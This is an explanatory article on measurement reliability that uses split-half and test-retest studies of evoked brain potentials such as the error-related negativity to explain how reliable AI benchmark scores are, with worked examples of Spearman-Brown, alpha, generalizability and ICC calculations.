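# Reliability of AI benchmark scores: lessons from split-half and test-retest studies of evoked brain potentials

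## Noisy scores in brain recordings and AI benchmarks

In psychological testing, reliability is how similar a person's score would be if they were measured again. A score with low reliability is a poor guide to how two people differ, because too much of the gap between their scores is due to chance. The statistics psychologists use for reliability apply to any score that is partly due to chance. One such score is the size of an evoked potential, the brain's small electrical response to an event such as a sound. Another is the percentage of questions that an AI model answers correctly on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for grading the answers.

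Evoked potentials and AI benchmark scores are both averages over many noisy observations, and people use both to make comparisons. Psychiatric researchers hope that evoked potentials will help them predict which patients will fall ill. AI developers and their customers use benchmark scores to decide which model is better. Brain researchers have studied for decades how reliable one person's evoked potential is. The study of benchmark reliability is newer, and the brain researchers' methods apply to it only partly.

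### From single trials to a person's score

Electrodes on the scalp pick up the brain's ongoing electrical activity, the electroencephalogram (EEG). When a person hears a tone, the brain's response, called an evoked potential or event-related potential (ERP), adds a few millionths of a volt to that activity. Luck, Stewart and colleagues (2021) note in *Standardized Measurement Error* that the noise around it may be ten times larger. A single trial (one presentation of a stimulus or one response by the participant) therefore shows almost nothing about the ERP.

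Researchers get round this by presenting the stimulus many times. They cut out the stretch of recording around each presentation, line the stretches up at the moment of the stimulus, and average them. The response comes at about the same point in every stretch, so it remains in the average. Unrelated activity is positive on some trials and negative on others, so most of it cancels. Averaging assumes that the brain responds in the same way on every trial and that the background is random, as *Single-trial ERP Quantification Using Neural Networks* makes explicit. Neither assumption holds exactly, because attention wanders and people tire.

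The averaged waveform has several peaks and troughs, called components, which researchers identify by their timing, direction and place on the scalp. The P300 (or P3) is a positive wave that begins roughly 300 milliseconds after a rare or surprising stimulus. The error-related negativity is a negative wave that peaks about 50 milliseconds after a person makes a mistake. Researchers have measured it in people from 5 to 80 years old, according to *Enhanced Performance Monitoring as a Transdiagnostic Risk Marker*. A person's score is the number that researchers calculate from a component using a scoring rule, such as taking the mean voltage between 300 and 500 milliseconds.

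In an experiment by Luck and colleagues, one participant heard or saw 80 common stimuli and 20 rare ones. The voltage in the P300 window varied from trial to trial by a similar amount for both, with a standard deviation of 4.96 microvolts for the common stimuli and 5.73 for the rare. Averaging divides that noise by the square root of the number of trials, so the typical error of the average was 5.73/√20, or 1.28 microvolts, for the rare stimuli and only 0.56 for the common ones. When the researchers scored the time of the peak instead of the mean voltage, the common stimuli had the larger error, 35.2 milliseconds against 16.6 for the rare, even though they had four times as many trials. This was because their waveform was nearly flat and had no clear peak. The amount of noise therefore depends on the scoring rule as well as on the recording.

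Clinicians care about these scores because some of them may serve as biomarkers. The US Food and Drug Administration's *About Biomarkers and Qualification* describes a biomarker as a defined characteristic that indicates a normal biological process, a disease process or a response to a treatment. Researchers have proposed the error-related negativity as a marker of risk for anxiety disorders. The P300 is among the candidate biomarkers in a study that follows people at high clinical risk of psychosis at 43 sites on five continents. Mathalon, Nicholas and colleagues (2025) describe the study in *The electroencephalography protocol for the Accelerating Medicines Partnership® Schizophrenia Program*. In recent large studies, only about 15 to 20% of people at high clinical risk developed psychosis, and a useful biomarker would help to identify the people who will develop it.

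A difference between group averages is not enough for that purpose. *Toward precision EEG* compared several recording systems, three of which gave a significant group-level response. On those three, the P300 and an earlier component, the N100, reached significance in only 70 to 85% of individual participants, depending on the stimulus and the system.

Some well-known laboratory tasks have a further weakness, which *Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) discusses as the "reliability paradox". Psychologists designed many of these tasks to produce a strong effect within each person, which makes them good for showing that the effect exists. It can also make them bad at distinguishing between people, because if everyone responds in much the same way, there is little real difference to measure.

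### From answers to a model's score

*Demystifying evals for AI agents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a simple AI evaluation as a prompt, a response and a grading step. The model receives the prompt, which contains the question and any instructions, worked examples and required answer format. It builds its response piece by piece, assigning a probability to every possible next piece at each step. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice among these pieces. The software takes the most probable piece at a temperature of zero, and takes less probable ones more often at higher settings. A random seed is the starting number for the computer's random choices, and an evaluator can reuse it to try to reproduce them.

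Grading can be as simple as comparing a response with an answer key. For summaries, essays and other open-ended responses, evaluators often use an LLM judge, a large language model that grades another model's responses.

Each question or task in a benchmark is an item, and one complete pass of a model through the benchmark is a run. The usual score is the proportion of correct outputs across the items, according to *New Report* (2026) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A model that gets 164 of 200 items right scores 82%.

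The 82% score could easily have been different. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from the Stanford AIMS Lab, opens with an invented but realistic example. A team ranks ten models, a colleague repeats the work the next day, and the top two swap places. The models haven't changed, but the colleague used a slightly different prompt template, another random seed and a different subset of human graders. The choice of questions is a fourth source of variation, which is easy to forget because the questions stay the same from run to run. The 200 items are a sample of all the questions the benchmark's builders might have written, and the ranking would be somewhat different with another sample.

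### True score, error and reliability

Classical test theory, the oldest formal account of such variation, splits every score into two parts:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average over endless repetitions of the measurement. Luck and colleagues illustrate this with a participant who could sit through the same recording session 10,000 times without learning or tiring. If a researcher computed a P300 score from each session, the average of those scores would be very close to the true score, and the difference between that average and any one session's score would be that session's error. The scores would vary more with 25 trials per session than with 100. For a model, the true score is the average benchmark score over endless runs.

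Whether the error matters depends on what the scores are meant to tell apart, which psychologists call the object of measurement. In the psychosis study it is a person, and in a ranking of AI systems it is a model. A reliability coefficient is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between the objects of measurement, and it is specific to the panel, the set of people or models being compared. For example, a thermometer whose readings vary by half a degree can tell a refrigerator from a living room, but it can't reliably distinguish two bedrooms that differ by a fifth of a degree.

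An engineer would probably judge that thermometer only by how much its readings wander. Rocha and colleagues point out that "reliability" in physics and engineering often means the consistency of an instrument, whereas in psychology it usually means how consistently scores distinguish people. In discussions of AI, a reliable model can also mean one that seldom fails. A model that failed every item on every run would be unreliable in that sense, even though its score of zero would repeat perfectly.

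Nobody can repeat a session 10,000 times, so researchers estimate reliability from the data they can get. They commonly do this in three ways, which a school spelling test can illustrate. Suppose a teacher gives thirty pupils forty words to spell. If she repeats the test two weeks later and checks how well the two sets of scores agree, she is measuring test-retest reliability. If she has time for only one sitting, she can measure split-half reliability by scoring the odd-numbered and even-numbered words separately and comparing the two scores. This estimate needs a correction, because a twenty-word test is noisier than the full forty-word test. She can also measure internal consistency, the degree to which the parts of a test put the pupils in the same order, by checking across all the words whether pupils who spell one correctly also tend to spell the others correctly.

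Split-half and test-retest checks catch different errors. A pupil with a headache does badly on the odd and even words alike, so the two halves still agree, and the effect shows up only when the class sits the test again. An electrode that stays loose for a whole session can affect a brain recording in the same way. On a benchmark, a prompt format that lowers one model's score may do so throughout the run, and the two halves will then agree on a score that another format would have changed. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* for applying psychologists' methods to AI. They point out that reliability in the psychologists' sense is broader than what computer scientists call replicability or robustness, since it also covers disagreement between items, raters and subsets of the data.

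None of the three methods would detect the error in a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Stanford AIMS Lab uses this example to distinguish reliability from accuracy. The thermometer gives consistent readings and ranks rooms correctly by warmth, even though every reading is wrong. In the equation above, the extra two degrees are part of the true score, because "true" there means only the instrument's average reading. Validity, which is whether a score measures what its users think it measures, is a separate property. A score needs some reliability to be valid, but even a highly reliable score can have no validity.

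Evoked-potential scores can also have a consistent bias. A researcher who scores a component by its highest point will tend to overestimate it when the waveform contains fast noise, because the highest point is likely to be one that the noise raised. For benchmarks, Stanford AIMS Lab suggests imagining a test made of 1,000 copies of the same easy question. The items would rank the models almost identically, provided that at least one model got the question wrong, but the total score would be nearly worthless as a measure of ability. A more realistic danger is that some models saw the questions during training. According to the textbook chapter, a benchmark with a very high internal-consistency coefficient of 0.95 might be a reliable measure of which models had seen the questions.

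### Two counterparts of a trial

Most of the vocabulary of brain recording translates directly into that of benchmarks.

| | Brain recording | AI benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Object of measurement | Person | Model |
| One occasion | Session | Run |
| Single observation | Trial | Item, or one of several answers to the same item |
| Scoring rule | For example, mean voltage from 300 to 500 milliseconds | Answer key or LLM judge |
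| Score | Size of the component in the averaged waveform | Proportion of correct answers |

A trial in a brain recording resembles two different things in an AI benchmark. It is like an item because it is one of the many pieces that make up a score, and it is like a second answer to a question the model has already had because it repeats the same event under the same conditions. Psychologists who study evoked potentials can often ignore the difference. Rocha and colleagues group trials with items as a single source of error. For the error-related negativity, they explain that trials are interchangeable because a person's first mistake in a task is as good as the fifth or the fiftieth, and one participant's first mistake does not correspond to another's. Benchmark items are not interchangeable, since question 7 is the same question for every model, may be much harder than question 8, and may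 be unusually hard for one model in particular.

AI evaluators use "trial" to mean a repeated answer to the same item. Anthropic defines a task as a single test and a trial as each attempt at it, and NIST refers to running more "trials per item". A psychologist who hears that an evaluator has added trials may well imagine a longer test, but the evaluator has asked the same questions again. It is safer to keep "trial" for brain recordings and use "items" and "repeated answers" for AI.

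Two models can both average 50% on a 100-item benchmark but have different sources of error. Model A always gets the same 50 items right, so it scores 50% on every run. Model B has an even chance on every item, so its score typically differs from 50% by about 5 points. Collecting ten answers to each item reduces Model B's error to about 1.6 points, just as extra trials make a P300 measurement more precise. Model A's error appears when the evaluator draws 100 new questions from the same subject. If Model A knows half the answers in that subject, its score will also typically differ from 50% by about 5 points. Only adding items reduces this error, because Model A's answers don't vary between runs.

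Real benchmarks contain both patterns. NIST reports that a set of language models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. One task consists of word problems about simple tables, and the other involves judging whether logical arguments are valid. The models answered repeated questions more consistently on the table task than on the logic task, but their performance varied more from one question to the next.

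Which of these variations counts as error depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the particular questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Model A's score has no error as a measure of benchmark accuracy, but it has an error of 5 points as a measure of generalized accuracy. Rerunning the same 100 items would not reveal that error.

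## What each reliability statistic counts as error

Each reliability coefficient counts different sources of variance as error, so one benchmark can have several correct reliabilities. An invented benchmark is useful for comparing them because its definition specifies the size of each source of error.

### An invented benchmark

Suppose an evaluator tests a panel of models on 200 items, with one prompt and one run, and gives each model a score from 0 to 100%. The scores differ for four reasons. The table gives the variance due to each, in squared percentage points.

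| Source | Variance | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 64 | Some models would do better than others on average, over all similar items and all reasonable prompts |
| Model-by-item | 4 | These 200 items happen to suit some models better than others |
| Model-by-prompt | 6 | This prompt happens to suit some models better than others |
| Run | 1 | A model's answers vary by chance from one run to the next |

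The model variance of 64 corresponds to a standard deviation of 8 points, so some models in the panel are much stronger than others. Variances from independent sources add, so the observed scores have a variance of 75.

The model-by-item variance of 4 already accounts for the test's length. On one item, where a model scores either 0 or 100, this variance would be 800, and averaging over 200 items divides it by 200. Averaging also reduces the run variance from 200 to 1, because the luck in one answer is independent of the luck in the next. It does not reduce the prompt variance, because every item comes with the same prompt.

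Ellis, Sijtsma and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability Theory for Measurements with Variable Test Length*, define reliability as a ratio:

reliability = true-score variance ÷ observed-score variance

Researchers can estimate this ratio by measuring the panel twice. If each model's score consists of a part that stays the same and an error that is independent each time, the correlation between the two sets of scores equals the constant part's share of the variance.

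If the evaluator reruns the benchmark with the same items and the same prompt, only the run-to-run luck changes. The constant part is 64 + 4 + 6 = 74, and the test-retest reliability is 74/75, or 0.99. Of that 74, 10 comes from the particular items and prompt, so a model that benefited from them the first time benefits equally the second time.

### From half a test to a whole one

An evaluator with only one run can split it into two halves of 100 items and correlate the models' scores on them. Both halves use the same prompt, so the constant part is 64 + 6 = 70. Halving the test doubles the item variance from 4 to 8 and the run variance from 1 to 2. The correlation is therefore 70/(70 + 8 + 2), or 0.875.

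That is the reliability of a 100-item test. The Spearman-Brown correction converts it to the reliability of the full test, where r is the correlation between the halves:

full-test reliability = 2r ÷ (1 + r)

A half-test correlation of 0.72, for example, becomes 1.44/1.72, or 0.84. For the invented benchmark, 0.875 becomes 70/75, or 0.93. The formula works because doubling the length of a test halves the error variance of its average score and leaves the real variance unchanged.

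The predicted reliability of a test K times as long is K × r ÷ (1 + (K − 1) × r), where r is the reliability of the original test. In an example from Stanford AIMS Lab, a 50-item benchmark with a reliability of 0.80 would reach 0.89 with 100 items and 0.94 with 200. The gains get smaller because there is less error left to remove.

Brain researchers use the same correction. Ellis and colleagues analysed the error-related negativity in the flanker task, in which participants must identify the middle letter of a row under time pressure. Averages from the first and second halves of each person's mistakes correlated at 0.496, which the correction raises to 0.663. Across 1,000 random splits of the trials, the corrected values averaged 0.665 with a standard deviation of 0.039, so a single split can easily be off by a few hundredths.

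People make different numbers of mistakes, so the test length differs from person to person. Participants with at least two usable trials had 21 on average, which gave a predicted reliability of 0.81 for their averaged scores. Ellis and colleagues show that the prediction should use the harmonic mean instead, which gives more weight to people with few trials because their averages are the noisiest. The harmonic mean was only about 10, which lowered the estimate to 0.67. Benchmarks avoid this problem as long as every model answers every item.

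The correction also requires two halves that measure the same thing equally well. Random halves of a 200-item benchmark usually come close to meeting this requirement. An evaluator who put the algebra questions in one half and the history questions in the other would probably underestimate the benchmark's reliability.

### Cronbach's alpha

Cronbach's alpha removes the need to choose a split, because it is in effect an average over all of them. For a test of k items,

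alpha = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score)

Each variance is calculated across the models in the panel, and the total score is the sum of the item scores. When items are scored only as right or wrong, psychologists call the same quantity KR-20.

*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) explains that the variance of a total equals the sum of the item variances plus twice the sum of the covariances between pairs of items. This is why the formula for alpha measures agreement among items. If the items have nothing in common, the covariances are zero and so is alpha. The more similarly the items rank the models, the larger the variance of the total and the closer alpha gets to 1.

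If all the items have the same variance, alpha depends only on the number of items and the average correlation between them, and it equals the Spearman-Brown formula applied to a single item. Any two items in the invented benchmark correlate at only 70/1,070, or 0.065, yet 200 of them have an alpha of 0.93, the same as the corrected split-half figure. A long benchmark can therefore have a high alpha even if its items are only weakly correlated.

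Alpha depends on the assumption that the errors on different items are uncorrelated. Ellis and colleagues regard this as the only fundamental assumption of classical test theory and reject the claim that items must also be parallel (have identical true scores and equal error variances). If errors are uncorrelated, alpha is never higher than the true reliability. The two are equal when every item reflects ability equally strongly, even if some items are harder than others.

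Real benchmark items seldom meet that condition. A handful may separate the strongest models while nearly every model gets the rest right, and alpha is then too low. Stanford AIMS Lab prefers McDonald's omega in such cases. It gives each item a loading, which is a number for how strongly the item reflects ability:

omega = (sum of loadings)² ÷ ((sum of loadings)² + sum of the items' error variances)

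Correlated errors can make alpha too high. In the invented benchmark, a prompt that suits a model raises its score on many items at once, just as greater ability would, so alpha counts the 6 squared points of variance from prompt luck as real differences between models. Several questions about one passage can have a similar effect, because a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong.

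Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found correlated errors in an LLM judge that marked short science answers against ten-point checklists. The scores were meant to tell answers apart, not models. The judge was wrong on 4.72% of its verdicts in the 180 answers Zhu could analyse. Independent errors at that rate would have given an average alpha of 0.470. The judge's errors clustered within answers and questions, and the actual alpha was 0.522. Perfectly correct verdicts would have given 0.523, so the 0.522 cannot be read as the judge's reliability.

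### Fixed, random and hidden facets

The rerun gave a reliability of 0.99 and the split halves gave 0.93, but neither method counts variation between prompts as error. To find out whether the ranking would hold with other questions and another prompt, the evaluator has to change both. The two sets of scores then share only the model variance, so the reliability is 64/75, or 0.85.

The relevant figure depends on how the scores will be used. It is 0.99 for a company that wants to know whether it can reproduce its own leaderboard, and 0.93 if the company will always use this prompt but cares about other questions on the same subject. For a claim that one model is better than another in general, the relevant figure is 0.85, and citing 0.99 would be a mistake.

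In generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, researchers must state which question they are asking. A facet is a condition of measurement that could vary, such as the items, the prompt or the judge. It is random if the conditions in the study represent a larger set, and fixed if the researcher cares only about those conditions.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats items and prompt variants as random because the results should hold for other items and variants that an evaluator might have drawn. Messing treats the model and the temperature as fixed. Evaluators usually pick a judge model on purpose, and Messing compares temperature to a dose. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models with different scaffolds, the software that surrounds a model and manages its work. It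 treats scaffolds and benchmarks as random, since its question was whether a model would keep its position if either changed.

Fixing a facet moves its interaction with the models from the error into the real variance. With the prompt fixed, the 6 squared points of model-by-prompt interaction count as real variance, and the coefficient is 0.93 again. The arithmetic is the same if the evaluator never tried a second prompt. Rocha and colleagues call a facet that a study never varies a hidden facet. In brain recording, the hardware and the task are often hidden facets because few studies compare several kinds of hardware or several tasks. The resulting reliability applies only to that hardware and task, and is probably too high for any broader claim.

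The generalizability coefficient puts the random facets into one formula:

generalizability coefficient = model variance ÷ (model variance + relative error variance)

relative error variance = model-by-item variance ÷ number of items + model-by-prompt variance ÷ number of prompts + leftover variance ÷ number of answers per model

For the invented benchmark, the relative error variance is 800/200 + 6/1 + 200/200 = 11, which again gives 64/75. A real analysis may need further terms, such as one for prompts that suit a particular model only on particular items.

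In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) uses a similar formula, with LLM judges in place of prompts, and notes that adding items cannot reduce the error from model-by-judge variance, because that variance is not divided by the number of items. The same is true of model-by-prompt variance in the invented benchmark. With only one prompt, the coefficient could not rise above 64/70, or 0.91, however many items were added.

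Researchers apply generalizability theory in two phases. In a generalizability study, or G study, they estimate the variance components from data in which the facets vary. In a decision study, or D study, they put those components into the reliability formula with different numbers of items, prompts or runs to predict the reliability of designs that nobody has tried yet.

The G study needs more than one answer per item. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that with only one, no analysis can separate the model-by-item variance from the run variance, because a model that fails an item may be bad at it or may have been unlucky. The evaluator of the invented benchmark would need repeated answers to separate the model-by-item variance (4) from the run variance (1), and at least two prompts to detect the variance that comes from prompts (6).

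### Rankings and absolute scores

The four variances leave out differences in difficulty between test items. Suppose a new set of 200 items is harder and lowers every model's score by 3 points. The ranking and the gaps between models stay the same, but a model that scored 82% now scores 79% and no longer meets a customer's requirement of at least 80%.

Relative error includes only what affects some models more than others. Absolute error also includes the shifts that all models share. The dependability coefficient has the same form as the generalizability coefficient but uses absolute error:

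dependability coefficient = model variance ÷ (model variance + absolute error variance)

If shared differences in item and prompt difficulty add a variance of 5 to the invented benchmark, the absolute error variance is 16. The generalizability coefficient remains 0.85, but the dependability coefficient is 64/80, or 0.80.

Question difficulty cancels out only if all the models answer the same questions. If two developers test their models on different questions, one model may score higher because its questions were easier.

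Much of the error can cancel in this way. Messing estimated the sources of uncertainty in the mean score on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. Differences in difficulty between items accounted for about 80% of the variance, and items that were unusually hard or easy for particular models accounted for 10.5%. Both add error to an estimate of average accuracy, but the 80% would cancel in a comparison of models on the same questions.

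*AI Cartography* (2026) applies the same rule to whole benchmarks when it considers ranking models by their average score on six of them. Differences in difficulty between the benchmarks don't affect this ranking. Interactions between models and benchmarks count as error, as does the leftover noise, because both change a model's rank from one benchmark to the next.

A coefficient's name doesn't reliably show which kind of error it includes. Early in its chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab uses "generalizability coefficient" for a ratio with item difficulty in the denominator, which Rocha and colleagues would call a dependability coefficient. The chapter's later formula for designing evaluations has the same name but omits item difficulty.

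### Intraclass correlations

Many studies report an intraclass correlation (ICC), one of a family of coefficients computed from variance components. *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* lists the choices that define each coefficient: a one-way or two-way model, consistency or absolute agreement, and a single measurement or an average.

Suppose the evaluator runs the same 200 items under two prompts. The second prompt is stricter about answer format and lowers every model's score by 5 points. Because the items stay the same, the variance common to both sets of scores is 64 + 4 = 68. The model-by-prompt and run variances make up the noise, 6 + 1 = 7. The 5-point shift produces a further variance of 12.5 between the prompts.

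A two-way model includes a term for such a shift. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write it in a form that becomes, for this example,

score = overall mean + model's deviation from the mean + prompt's shift + noise

The consistency ICC ignores the shift and the agreement ICC counts it as error:

consistency ICC = 68 ÷ (68 + 7) = 0.91

agreement ICC = 68 ÷ (68 + 12.5 + 7) = 0.78

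The consistency and agreement forms of the intraclass correlation (ICC) correspond, respectively, to the relative and absolute error of generalizability theory. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), a study of LLM judges, reports both. The consistency ICC shows whether human and LLM judges agree on which responses are better, and the agreement ICC shows whether the LLMs also use the rating scale as the humans do.

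The one-way model has no term for the shift, so it is suitable when there is none. Liljequist and colleagues show that if there is a shift, the one-way ICC estimates neither consistency nor agreement. For the two prompts it would be about 0.76, lower than both the consistency and agreement ICCs. Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating all three ICCs. If the values are nearly equal, there is no sign of a shift. If consistency is clearly higher than agreement, there probably is one, and researchers should report both.

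In practice researchers don't know the variances in advance and work them out from mean squares. With two prompts, the between-model mean square is twice the variance of the models' average scores, or about 143 in this example. The residual mean square, which measures what is left after removing the model and prompt averages, is about 7. For k measurements of each model,

consistency ICC = (between-model mean square − residual mean square) ÷ (between-model mean square + (k − 1) × residual mean square)

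This gives 136/150, or 0.91, as before.

Like the consistency ICC, a Pearson correlation is unaffected by a shift, but it is also unaffected by a change of scale. If the second prompt doubled every model's distance from the average and there was no noise, the Pearson correlation would be 1, but the consistency ICC would be 0.80 because the gaps between models would have changed.

A single-measurement ICC gives the reliability of one score, and an average-measurement ICC gives the reliability of the mean of several scores. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses* reports both for three evaluators who rated 132 chatbot answers to dental patients' questions. In the invented example, averaging over the two prompts would halve the noise variance and raise the consistency ICC from 0.91 to 0.95 (68/71.5).

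The distinction can affect which test a researcher chooses. Rocha and colleagues describe a comparison of the error-related negativity in the flanker task and two other tasks. The single-trial ICC was similar in all three, but people made more mistakes in the flanker task, so their scores on it averaged more trials. The dependability of those scores was 0.86, compared with 0.76 and 0.77 for the other tasks.

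### Errors in points

A coefficient has no units, so it can't tell a reader how seriously to take a 5-point lead. The standard error of measurement (SEM) gives the typical error in one score, in points:

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

SD is the standard deviation of the observed scores. Since 1 − reliability is the share of their variance that is error, the SEM is the square root of the error variance. The invented benchmark has an SD of √75, or 8.7 points. With new items and a new prompt, the error variance is 11, so the SEM is 3.3 points. The SEM is 2.2 points for the split halves and 1.0 for the rerun.

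The gap between two models contains the errors of both scores, so its standard error is √2 times as large. If the errors follow a normal distribution, they will produce a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time when the models are really equal. This gives the minimum detectable difference:

minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √2 × SEM

For the invented benchmark, it is 2.8 points for a rerun, 6.2 points for new items under the same prompt, and 9.2 points for new items and a new prompt. A 5-point lead is therefore larger than run-to-run variation would normally produce, but the choice of items and prompt could easily explain it.

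The gap between two scores is more uncertain than either score alone, though the two uncertainties are easy to confuse. Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter gives the example of a benchmark with an SD of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90. Its SEM is 1.58 points, so an interval of two SEMs extends 3.2 points on either side of a model's score. The lab warns that models closer than this may swap ranks. Models slightly further apart may also swap, because the minimum detectable difference is 4.4 points.

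### The same benchmark with closer rivals

If the evaluator keeps only models of similar ability, whose true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 8, the model variance falls from 64 to 4. The items, the prompt and the amount of noise stay the same.

| What changes between measurements | Error variance | Reliability, mixed panel | Reliability, close rivals | SEM (points) | Minimum detectable difference (points) |
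|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run only | 1 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Items and run | 5 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| Items, prompt and run | 11 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 3.3 | 9.2 |

Among the close rivals, the coefficient for new items and a new prompt has dropped from 0.85 to 0.27, although the test itself is no worse. Nearly three-quarters of the variance in their scores is now error. The coefficient for a rerun would still look reassuring at 0.93. The same arithmetic explains the reliability paradox in brain research, where a task with a strong effect may be poor at telling people apart.

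The SEM stays the same because the SD and the reliability fall together. The calculation is correct only if both come from the same panel. An evaluator who combined the mixed panel's reliability of 0.85 with the close rivals' SD of 3.9 points would get an SEM of 1.5 points, less than half the correct figure.

In Zhu's simulation, alpha rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers went from nearly uniform in quality to very mixed, even though the judge's error rate stayed at 4.72%. Judges with different error rates could also have similar alphas. One with a 20% error rate had an alpha of 0.457 on answers that varied widely in quality, and one with a 10% error rate had 0.451 on answers that varied less.

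Actual benchmark data show the same loss of spread. Anand had LLM judges score AI systems' responses to four sets of items. When the systems included older models, real differences between them accounted for 4.1 to 19.2% of the variance in individual scores. Among ten current frontier models, the share was only 1.9 to 4.2% on three of the four sets.

An SEM can still change with the panel. Models from one developer may have similar strengths and weaknesses, which would reduce the model-by-item variance. Percentage scores also become less noisy near the top of the scale. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 200 items correctly, its score has a standard error of 3.5 points, but at 95% the standard error is only 1.5 points. The real gaps between models also shrink near the top. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that a benchmark may have a high overall reliability and still be unable to rank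 the strongest models, because every item is easy for them.

The SEM has another advantage when the panel is small. A reliability coefficient requires an estimate of how much the models really differ, which is hard to get from a few models. Anand had only 42 systems but tens of thousands of judgments for estimating the error. The minimum detectable difference was uncertain by about 7% either way, and the system variance by more than 100%. Anand therefore treats the minimum detectable difference as the main result and gives the coefficient only as a range.

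A generalizability coefficient estimated from only a few models may be almost useless. *Safety Under Scaffolding* tested six models, and interactions between models and benchmarks made up about 59% of the variance in its main analysis. Three alternative analyses gave coefficients of 0.58, 0.37 and 0.00. Each interval ran from zero to at least 0.75, so the data were compatible with both a purely random ranking and a fairly reliable one.

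## Split-half and retest studies of evoked potentials

In the invented benchmark, reliability was higher between a run and its rerun (0.99) than between two halves of one run (0.93), because the rerun repeated the same questions. Studies of evoked potentials usually find lower reliability between sessions than between halves of one session. Brain recordings have no particular questions to repeat, and a second session adds new errors because a technician has to refit the electrodes and the participant may be sleepier or less interested.

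### Agreement within a session and between sessions

Olvet and Hajcak (2009), in *Reliability of error-related brain activity*, measured both kinds of reliability in the same 45 students. In their version of the flanker task, students pressed a button to show which way the middle arrow in a row of five was pointing. Each session had 240 trials. After every block of 30, students saw a message to respond faster if they had more than 90% right, or to be more accurate if they had 75% or less, so that most of them kept making some mistakes. The students returned two weeks later and repeated the procedure.

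Olvet and Hajcak measured split-half reliability by comparing each student's odd and even trials and applying the Spearman-Brown correction. They measured test-retest reliability by correlating the scores from the two sessions. Besides the error-related negativity, they scored a smaller negative wave that follows correct responses, and the error positivity, which appears 200 to 400 milliseconds after a mistake.

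| Score | Split-half reliability, first session | Test-retest reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the error-related negativity | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Size of the correct-response wave | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Size of the error positivity | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Error-related negativity minus correct-response wave | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Time of the error-related negativity's peak | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Time of the correct-response wave's peak | 0.88 | −0.02 |

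Every score was more consistent within a session than between sessions. For the size of the error-related negativity, the split-half reliability implies that trial-to-trial noise made up 12% of the variance in students' scores, and the retest reliability implies that error of all kinds made up 30%. The 18% difference came from conditions that lasted through a session but had changed two weeks later. Olvet and Hajcak suggest that these conditions included electrode placement and the students' level of arousal.

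Results from a single session can be misleading, as they were for the timing of the correct-response wave. Its split-half reliability of 0.88 would have suggested a good measure of a lasting trait, but the students' peak times in the first session were unrelated to those in the second. Olvet and Hajcak point out that peak time depends partly on how long a person takes to start the response, as well as on the brain process they wanted to measure.

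### How many trials a score needs

The high reliability of the correct-response wave was probably due partly to the amount of data. In the first session, the average student contributed 213 usable correct trials but only 26 mistakes.

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability increases with the number of mistakes each person makes. In the flanker data of Ellis and colleagues, a harmonic mean of about 10 mistakes per person gave a reliability of 0.67, which implies about 0.17 for a single trial. Six mistakes would then give 0.55, 12 would give 0.71, 20 would give 0.80 and 45 would give 0.90. Olvet and Hajcak excluded students who made fewer than six mistakes, because their laboratory had found that six were enough for a stable error-related negativity. Six may be enough to show that a person produces the wave, but by this estimate 45% of the variance between people would still be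 error.

Olvet and Hajcak also compared students who made few mistakes (20 on average) with students who made many (36). They found retest correlations of 0.64 and 0.72 and concluded that the number of mistakes makes little difference, but their groups were too small to establish this. With 22 students, a correlation of 0.64 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.30 to 0.84. The formula also predicts only a modest gain in reliability within a session, from 0.80 with 20 mistakes to 0.88 with 36.

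Adding trials reduces only the error that varies from trial to trial. Olvet and Hajcak's figures imply that a session of unlimited length would raise the test-retest reliability from 0.70 to about 0.80, and that averaging two ordinary sessions would raise it to 0.82. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* supports this with behavioural data from more than 250 people who completed tasks over several days. Reliability improved with the number of trials, but researchers may need more than one session to measure a stable trait.

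Researchers disagree about how to calculate reliability because people make different numbers of mistakes. Cronbach's alpha requires the same number of trials from everyone, so many studies calculate it from a small fixed number, such as each person's first eight mistakes. Using only the first eight would discard 69% of the scores in the data of Ellis and colleagues. It would also exclude everyone who made fewer than eight mistakes, so the coefficient would describe a less careful group than the one the researchers tested.

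Peter Clayson and co-authors recommend generalizability theory instead. They estimate the variance components with multilevel models, which work even when the number of trials differs between people. Rocha and colleagues, including Clayson, add that classical test theory usually combines all error into a single term, although error in brain recordings has several sources, including trials, sessions, tasks and hardware.

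Ellis and colleagues accept that argument for studies with several sources of error. Many studies have only one session, however, and for these they offer two classical methods that keep all the data. The first method sorts people by their number of mistakes, estimates the reliability within each group and combines the results:

overall reliability = 1 − (sum over groups of: share of people × variance of their scores × (1 − their reliability)) ÷ variance of everyone's scores

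The second method assumes that trials are interchangeable and needs only two variances and the harmonic mean number of trials. The variance of single-trial scores is the true variance plus the error variance of one trial. The variance of people's average scores is the true variance plus that error variance divided by the harmonic mean number of trials. A researcher can use these two observed variances to solve for the true variance and the error variance.

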